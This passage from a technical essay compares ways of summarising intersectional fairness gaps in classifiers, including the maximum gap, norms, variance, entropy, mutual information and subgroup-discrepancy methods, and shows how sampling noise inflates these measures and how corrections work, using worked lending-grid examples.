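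Some researchers still report only marginal gaps. *Deep Fair Learning* (2025) reports them for several attributes at once, but acknowledges that its experiment therefore doesn't assess intersectional fairness.

The maximum gap is 0.30 for Grid C, so it reveals a disparity that the marginal gaps, which are both 0, do not. But it only covers the attributes that the auditor has crossed, and averaging over an omitted attribute can still hide a disparity. Suppose the lender also divides applicants into young and old, and gives each of the eight subgroups a TPR of either 0.90 or 0.60, so that changing any one attribute switches the rate. Every subgroup defined by race and sex then averages 0.75. An auditor who leaves out age would therefore find a maximum gap of 0, even though the gap across all eight subgroups is 0.30.

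Adding attributes can't continue indefinitely. Kearns and colleagues note that any imperfect classifier is unfair to the group of people it misclassified, so it can't have equal rates for every conceivable group. They propose instead checking a large but structured collection of groups, such as all those defined by combinations of protected attributes.

### Why comparing with the overall rate doesn't solve the problem

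The one-vs-mean comparison gives each subgroup its own deviation from the overall rate, and a plus or minus sign shows who is ahead. But it builds subgroup size into the result. If a subgroup makes up a share w of the creditworthy applicants and everyone else has an average TPR of r_rest, then the overall rate is r̄ = w·r_g + (1 − w)·r_rest, and so

r_g − r̄ = (1 − w)(r_g − r_rest)

A subgroup's deviation from the overall rate is its gap from everyone else multiplied by the share of people outside it. For a subgroup that makes up 90% of applicants, the deviation is only a tenth of the gap. If that majority has a TPR of 0.90 and the other 10% have 0.60, the overall rate is 0.87, so the majority deviates by 0.03 and the minority by 0.27. If the two rates were reversed, the overall rate would be 0.63 and the minority would again deviate by 0.27, this time because its rate was higher. This is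 why Wang and colleagues say that comparing subgroups with the overall rate flags minorities far more often.

Kearns and colleagues multiply each group's deviation by its share of the population, mainly because rates for tiny groups are hard to estimate. This weighting can overcorrect. Among the 500 creditworthy applicants in the earlier lending example, Black women had the largest deviation, at 0.18, and white men were 0.07 above the overall rate. Black women were 10% of those applicants and white men 40%, so their weighted deviations are 0.018 and 0.028. White men, whom the classifier served best, have the largest weighted deviation of any subgroup.

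The largest deviation loses much of the same information as the maximum gap. With equal subgroup sizes, it is 0.225 for Grid B and 0.15 for Grids A, C and D, so it does not distinguish those three.

### The maximum gap as an alarm

A defender of the maximum gap can reply that it was only meant to warn people that a model needs checking, not to show where the problem is. Grazioso and colleagues describe a use of this kind, in which practitioners choose the largest disparity they will tolerate and accept any model below it. European law also treats a statistical disparity as a reason to look further. The disparity doesn't prove discrimination, but it can shift the burden of proof to the organization responsible. The maximum gap is also simple. According to the World Health Organization's *Chapter 20. Pairwise summary measures of health inequality*, the difference and the ratio between two subgroups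 are the most common summaries in reports on health inequality, and a main reason is that they are easy to calculate and understand. Wang and colleagues accept that the maximum gap is useful, and ask only that auditors report other measures as well.

The defense works fairly well for the middle values when the lender is deciding whether to investigate. If the lender tolerates a gap of 0.10, all four grids exceed it and deserve investigation. The defense fails when the lender uses the maximum gap to compare classifiers. Grids B and D tie at 0.30, although the classifier in Grid D wrongly refuses 30 more people. The gap would also stay at 0.30 if Grid B deteriorated into Grid D, so the lender would get no new warning.

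It is easy to report which subgroup is worst off alongside the maximum gap. A program that computes the gap already has to find the highest and lowest rates, so it can name the subgroups with those rates without extra computation. If subgroups tie, it should name all of them. In Grid D, Black men and Black women tie for worst-off, so naming only Black men would omit Black women.

The arrangement is harder to recover. The maximum gap does flag Grid C, which an audit of marginal gaps would miss, but it doesn't help the lender choose a remedy. The lender can read the pattern from a table of four subgroups, but a person may not spot it by eye in a table of 48. The defense also depends on somebody looking at the table, and Monnier and colleagues observe that fairness scores often feed into highly automated workflows for selecting models or checking compliance, with little human review.

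## Summaries that use every subgroup

If an automated workflow accepts only one fairness score, that score can at least depend on every subgroup's rate. Monnier and colleagues divide building a score into three steps. The auditor chooses what to compare each subgroup with, decides whether to give some gaps more weight, and combines the gaps into one number. The maximum gap comes from comparing every pair of subgroups, weighting the pairs equally and keeping only the largest gap.

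### What to compare each subgroup with

In Grid B, three subgroups have a TPR of 0.90 and Black women have 0.60. Comparing every pair gives gaps of 0 among the three subgroups and 0.30 between each of them and Black women. The one-vs-mean comparison instead measures each subgroup against the overall rate, which the lower TPR for Black women pulls down to 0.825. Black women are 0.225 below that rate, and each of the other subgroups is 0.075 above it.

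*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) compares each subgroup with everyone outside it, so a subgroup's own members don't shrink its gap. This increases the shortfall for Black women in Grid B from 0.225 to 0.30. The method also counts only gaps that are too large to attribute to chance.

### Combining the gaps

The most familiar way to combine a list of gaps is a norm, which is a measure of the overall size of a list of numbers. For gaps Δ₁ to Δₙ and a chosen number q, the L_q norm is

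L_q = (|Δ₁|^q + |Δ₂|^q + … + |Δₙ|^q)^(1/q)

With q = 1 this is the plain sum of the gaps. With q = 2 it is the square root of the sum of their squares, so one large gap counts for more than several small ones with the same total. As q increases, the largest gap dominates, and in the limit

L∞ = max |Δᵢ|

For pairwise gaps, L∞ is the maximum gap, so the usual summary is the extreme end of a range.

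Grid A has TPRs of 0.90, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.60. Its six pairwise gaps are 0, four of 0.15 and one of 0.30, which add up to 0.90. Grid B's gaps also add up to 0.90. The tie is no accident. If four subgroup rates in increasing order are r₁, r₂, r₃ and r₄, then

sum of pairwise gaps = 3(r₄ − r₁) + (r₃ − r₂)

The sum depends on the maximum gap and on the distance between the two middle rates, but not on where those middle rates lie. The middle rates are both 0.75 in Grid A and both 0.90 in Grid B, so the distance between them is zero in each grid and the sum is the same. The L2 norm differs, at 0.42 for A and 0.52 for B. The repair that turned Grid D into Grid B left the maximum gap unchanged, but it lowered the sum from 1.20 to 0.90 and the L2 norm from 0.60 to 0.52.

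An ordered weighted average gives the auditor finer control. The auditor sorts the gaps from smallest to largest, δ₁ to δₙ, and assigns each position a weight:

OWA = w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ

The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. Putting all the weight on the last position gives the maximum gap, and equal weights give the average gap. As a middle option, an auditor can average only the largest few gaps. The average of the four largest gaps is 0.19 for Grid A, 0.23 for B and 0.30 for C and D. Averaging the three largest gives 0.20 for A and 0.30 for the rest, so B no longer scores better than C. *MESD* (2026) uses an average of the worst cases, which financial analysts call conditional value at risk, to compare how stable a model's explanations are across intersectional subgroups.

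A third method counts the gaps that exceed some tolerance ε:

share above ε = (number of gaps larger than ε) / n

The share of pairs whose gap exceeds a tolerance of 0.20 is 1/6 for Grid A, 3/6 for B and 4/6 for C and D. With a tolerance of 0.10, it is 5/6 for A and unchanged for the others. Grid A goes from best to worst because four of its gaps are 0.15. Anyone who sets the tolerance after seeing the rates can therefore choose which grid ranks best. The share also doesn't reflect how far a gap exceeds the tolerance. If Black women's TPR in Grid B fell from 0.60 to 0.10, the share at a tolerance of 0.20 would still be 3/6.

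### Variance, entropy and mutual information

Variance measures the spread of the rates themselves. If r̄ is the plain average of the K subgroup rates,

variance = (1/K) Σ (r_g − r̄)²

*De-biasing "bias" measurement* divides by K − 1 instead of K, which doesn't change the ranking of classifiers tested on the same subgroups. The variance is 0.01125 for Grid A, 0.016875 for B and 0.0225 for C and D. The standard deviation is easier to read because it is on the same scale as the TPR. It is 0.11 for A, 0.13 for B and 0.15 for C and D.

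The L2 norm of the pairwise gaps contains the same information as the variance, so reporting both is redundant. The squared pairwise gaps add up to K² times the variance, so the norm equals K times the standard deviation. For Grid A, the squared gaps add up to 16 × 0.01125 = 0.18, so the norm is √0.18 ≈ 0.42.

Economists developed generalized entropy to measure income inequality. Applied to subgroup rates, it is

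GE = [1 / (Kα(α − 1))] Σ [(r_g / r̄)^α − 1]

where α can be any number except 0 and 1. Two fairness toolkits, IBM's AI Fairness 360 and LinkedIn's LiFT, use it to summarize differences between groups. With α = 2 it equals the variance divided by 2r̄², which gives 0.0100 for Grid A, 0.0124 for B and 0.0200 for C and D. Dividing by the average creates the same difficulty as the min-max ratio, because the answer depends on whether the auditor counts approvals or refusals. If the auditor uses miss rates, the scores become 0.090 for A, 0.276 for B and 0.180 for C and D, and Grid B goes from second-best to worst. The variance is identical for approvals and refusals.

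Mutual information measures how much someone would learn about the classifier's decision by being told a person's subgroup. For the TPR, an auditor calculates it only among people whose true label is positive:

I(g; ŷ) = Σ P(g, ŷ) log [P(g, ŷ) / (P(g) P(ŷ))]

The sum runs over every combination of subgroup g and decision ŷ. If the subgroup and the decision are independent, P(g, ŷ) equals P(g) times P(ŷ), so each logarithm is zero and the total is zero. They are independent exactly when all subgroups have the same TPR. With natural logarithms, the mutual information is 0.032 for Grid A, 0.052 for B and 0.063 for C and D.

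| Summary | Grid A | Grid B | Grid C | Grid D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum gap | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Sum of pairwise gaps (L1) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| L2 norm of pairwise gaps | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Sum of deviations from the overall rate | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Share of pairs more than 0.20 apart | 1/6 | 3/6 | 4/6 | 4/6 |
| Share of pairs more than 0.10 apart | 5/6 | 3/6 | 4/6 | 4/6 |
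| Variance | 0.01125 | 0.016875 | 0.0225 | 0.0225 |
| Generalized entropy of TPRs (α = 2) | 0.0100 | 0.0124 | 0.0200 | 0.0200 |
| Mutual information | 0.032 | 0.052 | 0.063 | 0.063 |

Most rows give A and B different values, so using all the rates recovers information about the middle values that the maximum gap leaves out. It doesn't recover how the rates are arranged among the subgroups, so C and D still tie in every row.

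### Weights

Kearns and colleagues give larger subgroups more weight because those subgroups' rates are less noisy. An auditor can instead give smaller subgroups more weight, because they may be the most exposed to discrimination and the least visible in the data. Monnier and colleagues describe both options. For the earlier lender, whose 500 creditworthy applicants include 200 white men but only 50 Black women, changing only the weights can nearly triple the score. The average squared distance from the overall rate of 0.78 is 0.0066 if each subgroup counts in proportion to its size, 0.0110 if all four count equally, and 0.0177 if each counts in inverse proportion to its size.

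Mutual information weights each subgroup by P(g), its share of the people in the calculation. An auditor who uses it has therefore decided that a small subgroup's disadvantage should count for less.

### How often the summaries disagree

Monnier and colleagues ran three experiments to test whether these choices change verdicts. The first used five invented profiles, each with TPRs for four subgroups. Every summary ranked the profile with four equal rates as the fairest. The other four profiles all had rates ranging from 0.1 to 0.9, so they tied at a maximum gap of 0.8, but four other summaries each ranked them in a different order. One of these four profiles was the fairest of them by the L2 norm of pairwise gaps and the least fair by the share of gaps above a threshold. Grid A similarly has the lowest variance of the four grids but the most pairs more than 0.10 apart.

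Monnier and colleagues chose extreme profiles on purpose, so their first experiment shows only that reversals are possible. Their second experiment used real data, US census records from the UCI Adult collection, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The researchers trained seven standard models with default settings, including a decision tree, a random forest and three support vector machines (classifiers that separate cases with a boundary), and computed TPRs for ten subgroups defined by sex and race. Every model was the fairest under at least one summary. One of the support vector machines ranked first by mutual information and by the maximum gap, but last by every threshold share. The decision tree ranked poorly by the norms but first by the share of subgroup pairs whose TPRs differed by more than 0.20.

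This is good evidence that a company choosing among ordinary models could reach opposite conclusions by changing the summary, but weaker evidence about how much the models really differed. A ranking doesn't show how far apart the first and last models were. Some subgroups defined by race and sex in the Adult data also have fewer than 50 members, so chance can inflate the scores and reorder the models.

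In the third experiment, Monnier and colleagues generated 1,000 random profiles of four subgroups and another 1,000 of eight, and used Kendall's τ to compare how different summaries ranked them. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs of profiles that two summaries put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. τ was between 0.73 and 0.87 for four subgroups and between 0.49 and 0.79 for eight. Ignoring ties, two summaries with a τ of 0.87 order about one pair in fifteen differently, and two with a τ of 0.49 order about one pair in four differently. Agreement generally continued to fall as the number of subgroups rose to 20. The largest disagreement about a single profile was 853 places out of 1,000, between its rank by the sum of the deviations from the overall rate and its rank by the largest deviation.

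Random profiles test the formulas over a wide range of inputs, and the decline from four to eight subgroups is a warning for anyone crossing several attributes. But real subgroup rates are not random draws, so the experiment can't show how often the summaries would disagree about real classifiers. Rates for Black women and Black men may move together if the classifier badly handles something correlated with race, and a usable classifier seldom has a TPR of 0.1 for one subgroup and 0.9 for another. If one subgroup fell behind in every real classifier and all the others were equal, the sum, the L2 norm, the variance and the maximum gap would all increase with that one gap and rank every classifier identically. Real agreement could be higher or lower than in the experiment, depending on which patterns are common, and measuring it would take rates from many deployed classifiers.

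### Severe harm to one subgroup

The main objection to using every subgroup is the weakness of the average gap, which can hide a large harm to one of them. If one subgroup is a distance d from all the others, and the others are equal, then K − 1 of the K(K − 1)/2 pairs have a gap of d, so

average pairwise gap = 2d / K

For d = 0.30, the average is 0.15 with four subgroups and 0.0125 with 48, so crossing more attributes makes the same harm look smaller. Reporting the sum instead of the average avoids this, but a sum over four subgroups can't be compared with a sum over 48.

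Sums and averages also allow gains for some subgroups to offset a loss for another. Suppose the lender replaces a classifier whose TPRs are 0.90, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.60 with one whose TPRs are 0.88, 0.88, 0.88 and 0.56. The worst-off subgroup loses 4 points, but the sum of the pairwise gaps improves from 1.00 to 0.96 because the other three subgroups are now level. The variance worsens from 0.013 to 0.019, and the maximum gap from 0.30 to 0.32. This objection therefore applies most strongly to the plain sum or average, and less to summaries that square the gaps.

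Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson (2023), in *An intersectional framework for counterfactual fairness in risk prediction*, respond to the problem by reporting three numbers. They consider a hospital that uses a model to predict which patients will deteriorate without treatment, and treats the patients the model flags. A treated patient who recovers looks like a false alarm, even if the prediction was correct. If doctors treat one subgroup more often, or the treatment works better for it, ordinary error rates will misrepresent how well the model predicts for that subgroup. Wastvedt and colleagues therefore estimate "counterfactual" error rates, based on what would have happened to each patient without treatment.

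They then compute the average, maximum and variance of the absolute gaps between all pairs of subgroups. The average summarizes all the gaps, and the maximum shows a large gap that the average could hide. The variance helps distinguish evenly spaced error rates from a single extreme difference, but it can behave in unexpected ways because it is calculated from the gaps rather than the rates.

| | Grid A | Grid B | Grids C and D |
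|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Maximum gap | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Variance of the gaps | 0.009 | 0.027 | 0.024 |

Together the three numbers separate A, B and the pair C and D, which neither the average nor the maximum can do alone. But a lower variance of the gaps doesn't mean a fairer classifier. When Black men lose 30 points of TPR between Grid B and Grid D, the variance of the gaps falls from 0.027 to 0.024, while the variance of the rates rises, as it should.

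The proposal resolves the dilution objection for a human reader, who can see a small average beside a large maximum and investigate. To select a model automatically, the lender would need a further rule, since one model may have the better average and another the better maximum. The lender could, for example, reject any classifier whose maximum gap exceeds a limit and then choose the lowest average among those that remain. Such a rule prevents good results for other subgroups from outweighing a very large gap for one, and still favors classifiers that improve results for the subgroups in the middle.

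### The variance ratio

Many models produce a score or a price instead of a yes-or-no decision. For these, an auditor can ask how much of the variation in the scores lies between subgroups. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity-based measures of discrimination in insurance pricing*, define the measure as

UF = Var(E[π | D]) / Var(π)

where π is the price and D the protected group. The numerator is the variance of the groups' average prices, weighted by group size, and the denominator is the variance of all the prices. UF is 0 when every group has the same average price and 1 when everyone within a group pays the same price and only the group averages differ. The idea comes from sensitivity analysis, which studies how much each input to a model affects its output, and *Fairness seen as Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) had already applied it to fairness, including intersectional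 fairness.

Lee, Antonio and colleagues (2025) apply the ratio to crossed attributes in *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes*. They trained models on data from COMPAS, a tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and used sex, ethnicity and age as the protected attributes. Without a fairness penalty, the ratio on their validation data was 0.34, so about a third of the variation in predicted risk lay between subgroups. Under the strongest penalties they tried, the ratio fell to 0.09 with one method and 0.07 with another.

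Lee and colleagues nonetheless do not use the ratio to set the strength of the penalty, because it compares only averages. Two subgroups could have the same average risk score even if one had scores close to the average and the other had many very high and very low scores. If the court detained everyone above a high cutoff, it would jail far more people from the second subgroup. Lee and colleagues prefer the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the whole distribution of scores in each subgroup with the overall distribution. The choice of measure affects how much progress a developer appears to have made. One mild penalty cut the divergence by 74% but the variance ratio by only 35%.

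The problem with averages disappears for yes-or-no decisions, since a subgroup's approval rate describes its whole distribution. Among creditworthy applicants, the ratio is 0.060 for Grid A, 0.117 for B and 0.120 for C and D. However, multiplying every score by the same number leaves the ratio unchanged, so a lender that moved all its scores halfway towards the average would halve every gap between subgroup averages without lowering the ratio. The ratio also gives small subgroups little weight. Suppose one subgroup has a TPR of 0.30 and everyone else has 0.80. The ratio is 0.25 if the subgroup makes up half of the creditworthy applicants, but only 0.015 if it makes up 1% of them.

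### Mutual information in MIFair

*MIFair* (Monnier, George and colleagues, 2026) uses mutual information both to measure unfairness and to reduce it during training. It measures how much a chosen variable depends on the subgroup, and the choice of variable determines the fairness criterion. The classifier's decision gives a measure for demographic parity, the decision among people with a positive label gives one for equal opportunity, and whether the decision was correct gives one for equal accuracy. The same formula works for any number of subgroups and for more than two labels.

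On the Adult data, with eight subgroups defined by sex, race and relationship status, a strong enough penalty brought every pair of subgroups within 0.20 of each other on each of these rates. The TPR was the hardest to bring within this range, requiring a penalty about 80 times as strong as the selection rate did, and the results were weakest for non-white subgroups. Only about a quarter of the people in the data have a positive label, so the method had few cases for estimating those subgroups' TPRs.

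The experiment also shows that raw mutual information is hard to interpret. Before any penalty, the mutual information for the TPR was only 0.0029, yet at least one pair of subgroups differed in TPR by more than 0.20. A reader who saw 0.0029 without the table of rates would probably conclude there was nothing to fix. Dividing by the entropy of the decision, which is the largest value the mutual information could take, puts the score on a scale from 0 to 1 but does not remove the effect of subgroup size.

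A comparison of MIFair with an earlier training method shows again that the choice of summary can determine which method looks fairer. The earlier method was designed to reduce the sum of the subgroups' deviations from the overall selection rate, while MIFair was designed to reduce mutual information. At the strongest penalty in the comparison, each did better on its own target. The earlier method had the lower sum, 0.081 against 0.191, and MIFair had slightly lower mutual information, 0.0045 against 0.0054. MIFair was 79% accurate. The earlier method was 60% accurate, below the roughly 75% that a program could achieve by labeling everybody a low earner. The figures at half strength are less trustworthy, because the earlier method's summed deviation of 0.021 and mutual information of 0.32 can't both describe the same yes-or-no decisions.

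### Which summary suits which pattern

In *Beyond Base Metric*, Monnier and colleagues advise auditors to decide which pattern of disparity would be worst in their setting and then choose a summary that gives it a high score. They describe three patterns: one subgroup far from the rest, blocks of subgroups with equal rates within each block, and a gradual slope with small differences everywhere. Grid B has an isolated subgroup, and Grids C and D have two blocks. A slope with the same maximum gap would have TPRs of 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60.

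| Summary | Isolated subgroup | Two blocks | Gradual slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest deviation from the overall rate | 0.225 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Sum of deviations from the overall rate | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Share of pairs more than 0.05 apart | 3/6 | 4/6 | 6/6 |
| Share of pairs more than 0.20 apart | 3/6 | 4/6 | 1/6 |
| Sum of pairwise gaps | 0.90 | 1.20 | 1.00 |

The first three rows fit the advice. The largest deviation is highest for the isolated subgroup, the sum of deviations is highest for the blocks, and the share of pairs above a low tolerance is highest for the slope.

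Their suggestion to discourage isolated subgroups by using the share of pairs whose gap exceeds a high tolerance is less convincing. They propose it for COMPAS, where the worst outcome would be one subgroup facing a much higher risk of wrongful imprisonment. The share is higher for an isolated subgroup than for a gradual slope, but it is higher still for two blocks. With 48 subgroups, one isolated subgroup would account for only 4% of the pairs. An auditor worried about a single subgroup should use the largest deviation or the maximum gap, or require the share to be zero, which caps the maximum gap at the tolerance.

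For the Adult data, Monnier and colleagues propose summing the pairwise gaps, because a pervasive spread matters more than one extreme case when the aim is to find broad and persistent income inequality. They don't regard any of the patterns as worse in itself. With 100 creditworthy applicants in each subgroup, the isolated pattern produces 70 wrongful refusals, 40 of them of Black women, while the slope produces 100, spread more evenly. People who think concentrated harm is worse, because it can shut a whole subgroup out of credit, will prefer the slope, while those who want to minimize the number of people wronged will prefer the isolated pattern. More data would make the rates more precise but wouldn't settle that disagreement.

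Grazioso and colleagues point out that neither the EU's data protection regulation nor its AI Act specifies how to measure bias. That leaves the choice to the companies that build these systems, to standards bodies and ultimately to the interpretation of non-discrimination law. The AI Act's requirement to examine data for possible bias will apply to many high-risk systems from 2 December 2027. A company free to choose could compute a dozen summaries and publish the one that made its model look best. In the Adult experiment, each of the seven models ranked first on at least one summary. Companies should therefore choose the summary, the weights and any tolerance before seeing the results, and explain which pattern of harm these choices are meant to detect.

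## Telling real gaps from sampling noise

A subgroup's measured rate depends partly on which of its members happen to be in the test data. The maximum gap compares the highest measured rate with the lowest, so it tends to pick out subgroups whose rates are high or low by chance. It can therefore be large even when a classifier treats every subgroup alike.

Suppose a classifier is right about 80% of the people in every subgroup, so that the true maximum gap is 0, and an auditor tests it on 5,000 people. If each subgroup has n people in the test, the standard error of its accuracy, which is the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one, is

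standard error = √(0.8 × 0.2 / n)

With four equal subgroups, n is 1,250 and the standard error is 0.011. The highest of four draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.06 standard errors above the lowest, so the auditor should expect a maximum gap of about 0.02. With 100 subgroups, the standard error is 0.057 and the highest draw is on average 5.02 standard errors above the lowest, so the expected maximum gap is about 0.28.

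| Equal subgroups | People in each | Standard error | Expected range in standard errors | Expected maximum gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,250 | 0.011 | 2.06 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 500 | 0.018 | 3.08 | 0.06 |
| 50 | 100 | 0.040 | 4.50 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.057 | 5.02 | 0.28 |

These figures are calculations, not experimental results. The gap grows partly because each subgroup has fewer people and partly because, with more subgroups, an extreme rate is more likely to occur by chance. Even if every subgroup had 50 people, going from four subgroups to 100 would raise the expected gap from 0.12 to 0.28.

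Grids A to D all have a maximum gap of 0.30, with 100 creditworthy applicants in each of four subgroups. Sampling noise alone would produce a gap of about 0.08, so 0.30 is good evidence of a real disparity. But with 100 subgroups of 50 people each, even a classifier with no real disparity would produce a gap close to 0.30.

### Why the usual summaries run high

Summaries that use every subgroup have the same problem. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum et al., 2022) proves that the average deviation, the largest deviation and the variance all overstate disparity on average. For the deviations, the proof uses Jensen's inequality, which here means that the average absolute value of a fluctuating number is at least the absolute value of its average. If a subgroup's true deviation is 0 but its measured deviation is +0.05 half the time and −0.05 the other half, the measurements average 0 but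 their absolute values average 0.05.

Lum and colleagues used simulation to show that sampling noise tends to inflate the maximum gap, and a short argument leads to the same conclusion. The highest measured rate is never below the measured rate of the subgroup with the highest true rate, and that subgroup's measured rate is correct on average. The highest measured rate is therefore, on average, at least as high as the true maximum. By the same reasoning, the lowest measured rate is on average at least as low as the true minimum, so the measured gap is on average at least as large as the true gap.

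Their simulation divided 5,000 people into 5 to 150 equal subgroups and averaged the results over 1,000 repetitions. Every summary they tried was too high, and the error grew with the number of subgroups. This can mislead a company about where its classifier is unfair. If a spam filter's users fall into 15 age groups and 40 language groups, the filter will tend to look less fair by language than by age, even if its true rates vary equally across both.

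### Correcting the variance

The overstatement is easiest to remove from the variance, because its expected size has a simple formula. If s_g is the standard error of subgroup g's rate, then

corrected variance = measured variance − (1/K) Σ s_g²

The statistician Cochran introduced this correction in 1954, and researchers later used it to combine the results of many studies. For the lender with 500 creditworthy applicants and TPRs of 0.85, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60, the measured variance is 0.0123 (dividing by K − 1). Subtracting the average squared standard error of 0.0022 leaves a corrected variance of 0.0101, so noise accounts for about a sixth of the measured variance. For the 100 equally treated subgroups of 50, noise accounts for all of the measured variance. When the subtraction gives a negative number, Lum and colleagues replace it with zero.

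An auditor also needs to know how uncertain the corrected variance is, and a common way to estimate this is the bootstrap. The auditor draws a new sample of the same size from each subgroup's data, allowing the same person to appear more than once, then recalculates the variance and repeats this hundreds of times. The middle 95% of the results form a 95% interval.

But the bootstrap adds noise of its own. The measured rates already scatter around the true rates, and the resampled rates scatter around the measured ones. For a subgroup of n people with a true rate of μ, the sampling variance of a resampled rate is

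2μ(1 − μ)/n − μ(1 − μ)/n²

This is nearly twice the original μ(1 − μ)/n. With 50 people and a true rate of 0.8, it is 0.0063 instead of 0.0032, so the ordinary correction removes only about half the noise. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract the larger amount from each bootstrap result and call the difference the double-corrected variance.

The test of the intervals used 5,000 simulated people in 100 subgroups. The subgroups had either 50 people each or between 10 and 90, and their true rates were either all 0.8 or spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.9. A good 95% interval should contain the true variance in about 95% of repetitions. The table gives the actual percentages.

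| Subgroup sizes | True rates | Uncorrected | Corrected once | Double-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | 0.0 | 0.0 | 99.7 |
| Unequal | Equal | 0.0 | 0.0 | 99.3 |
| Equal | Unequal | 15.4 | 67.6 | 94.9 |
| Unequal | Unequal | 10.4 | 60.4 | 93.0 |

When the classifier treated all the subgroups equally, an auditor using the uncorrected or singly corrected interval would have found a disparity in all 1,000 repetitions. The double-corrected interval contained the correct answer, zero, more than 99% of the time.

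The correction also changed the conclusion on a real dataset. Lum and colleagues trained a model to predict high incomes from the Adult census data and examined its TPRs across five racial groups and eight age groups. The uncorrected intervals indicated clear disparities by both race and age, but the double-corrected intervals included zero. The TPR was especially vulnerable to sampling noise because it uses only people with high incomes, and some groups were already tiny. People over 85 made up 0.1% of the test data, or about 15 people, including those without high incomes. The corrected result is consistent with equal TPRs but does not show that they were equal.

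### Standards for a remedy

The corrected variance covers all the subgroups at once, so it can't show which have real gaps. Methods that examine subgroups one by one can, but they often control noise by protecting small subgroups less. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) proposes three criteria for judging such methods. Under "minimal justice", a method must not apply a lower standard to some groups, such as those that have historically faced discrimination. It should also apply one concept of fairness consistently, whether that is equal performance or good enough performance for everyone. And it should not reward developers for collecting less data or for making predictions they know are wrong.

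The corrected variance does well by these standards. It counts every subgroup equally and uses equality as its concept of fairness. Its average doesn't depend on how many people auditors test, provided they keep the negative values.

### Giving small subgroups less weight

Kearns and colleagues weight each group's deviation by the group's share of the population and call a classifier fair if no weighted deviation exceeds a chosen limit. This weighting reduces sampling noise. A subgroup that makes up a share w of n people has a standard error proportional to 1/√(wn). Multiplying by w makes the noise proportional to √(w/n), which is smaller for smaller subgroups. In the example with 100 subgroups of 50, the weighting cuts the noise in each deviation from 0.057 to 0.0006.

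The weighting shrinks real gaps in the same proportion. If the limit is 0.01, a subgroup with less than 1% of the population has no protection. As Himmelreich and colleagues point out, the classifier could be wrong about everyone in it and right about everyone else, and still pass.

They also object that collecting more data can make a classifier fail the method's test. Suppose accuracy is 15% for a subgroup and 85% overall. If the subgroup makes up 1% of the data, the weighted deviation is 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007. If the developer collects more data on the subgroup until it makes up 20%, the weighted deviation rises to 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, which the paper misprints as 0.014. For any limit between 0.007 and 0.14, the extra data change the verdict from "fair" to "unfair" although the classifier is the same.

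The second objection can be answered because Kearns and colleagues define the weight as the subgroup's share of the population, not of the dataset. An auditor who knows that share from a census can use it regardless of how many people the developer samples. This removes the incentive, but not the lower standard for small subgroups.

A newer method, Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy, compares each group's share of the people who received one decision with its share of those who received the other, and reports the largest difference across both marginal groups and subgroups (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2025, *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy*). Of the lender's 500 creditworthy applicants, the classifier approved 390 and refused 110. Black women are 8% of the approved and 18% of the refused, a difference of 0.10. Black applicants as a whole are 26% of the approved and 45% of the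 refused, a difference of 0.20, which is the largest for any group. The method therefore reports a disparity by race, although Black women have the lowest TPR.

Its main advantage is that the amount of data it needs grows with the number of attributes, not with the much larger number of groups. For p two-valued attributes and at least N people with each decision, the true discrepancy exceeds the measured one by at most

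4 √[(2p + ln(2/δ)) / 2N]

with probability at least 1 − 2δ. If N is 5,000 and δ is 0.05, this margin is 0.15 for five attributes and 0.19 for ten, even though the number of groups rises from 242 to 59,048. Margins this wide are not much use for certifying a classifier, but estimates were much more stable in practice. Němeček and colleagues ran the method on ten sets of US census data, one of which had more than five billion possible groups. Estimates from small samples were already close to those from the full data, and the search nearly always found the worst group within ten minutes. They considered only groups with at least ten people in the sample. A Python toolkit, *humancompatible.detect* (2025), makes the method available to auditors.

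The stability comes at the same price as before. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* proves that, when the method compares approved with refused people,

discrepancy = weighted deviation / (share approved × share refused)

where the weighted deviation is that of Kearns and colleagues. For the lender's Black applicants, this is 0.034 / (0.78 × 0.22) = 0.20. The divisor is the same for every group, so the two methods always select the same group as the worst. Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy is therefore a good way to search billions of groups for a disparity that affects many people, but it can miss severe mistreatment of a few.

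### Borrowing information from other people

An auditor can also steady a small subgroup's rate by combining its data with a prior assumption. In the simplest version, which Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness*, use as a baseline, the auditor adds α imaginary approvals and α imaginary refusals to every subgroup:

smoothed TPR = (approved + α) / (total + 2α)

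With α = 1, the estimated approval rate for the lender's 50 creditworthy Black women falls only from 0.600 to 0.596. For a subgroup with only one creditworthy applicant, whom the classifier approved, it falls from 1 to 0.67. Subgroups shrink quickly as the auditor adds attributes. In the Adult data, the smallest subgroup has 9,216 people when the auditor considers only gender, 963 after adding nationality, and 5 after adding race.

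This smoothing pulls every rate towards one half, so it can create a gap where none was visible. If everyone else has a TPR of 0.90, the subgroup with one approved applicant now seems to be 0.23 behind. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* similarly faults smoothed differential fairness, the log-ratio measure, because the choice of α largely determines the score when there are many attributes.

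Pulling small subgroups' estimates towards the average is more sensible. *MESD* does this when measuring how stable explanations are. It gives a subgroup's own average a weight of n/(n + λ) and gives the remaining weight to the average for everyone with the same true label. The same formula works for TPRs. If λ is 20 and the overall TPR is 0.80, a subgroup of 5 with a TPR of 0.40 gets a smoothed TPR of 0.72, while a subgroup of 50 with the same TPR gets 0.51.

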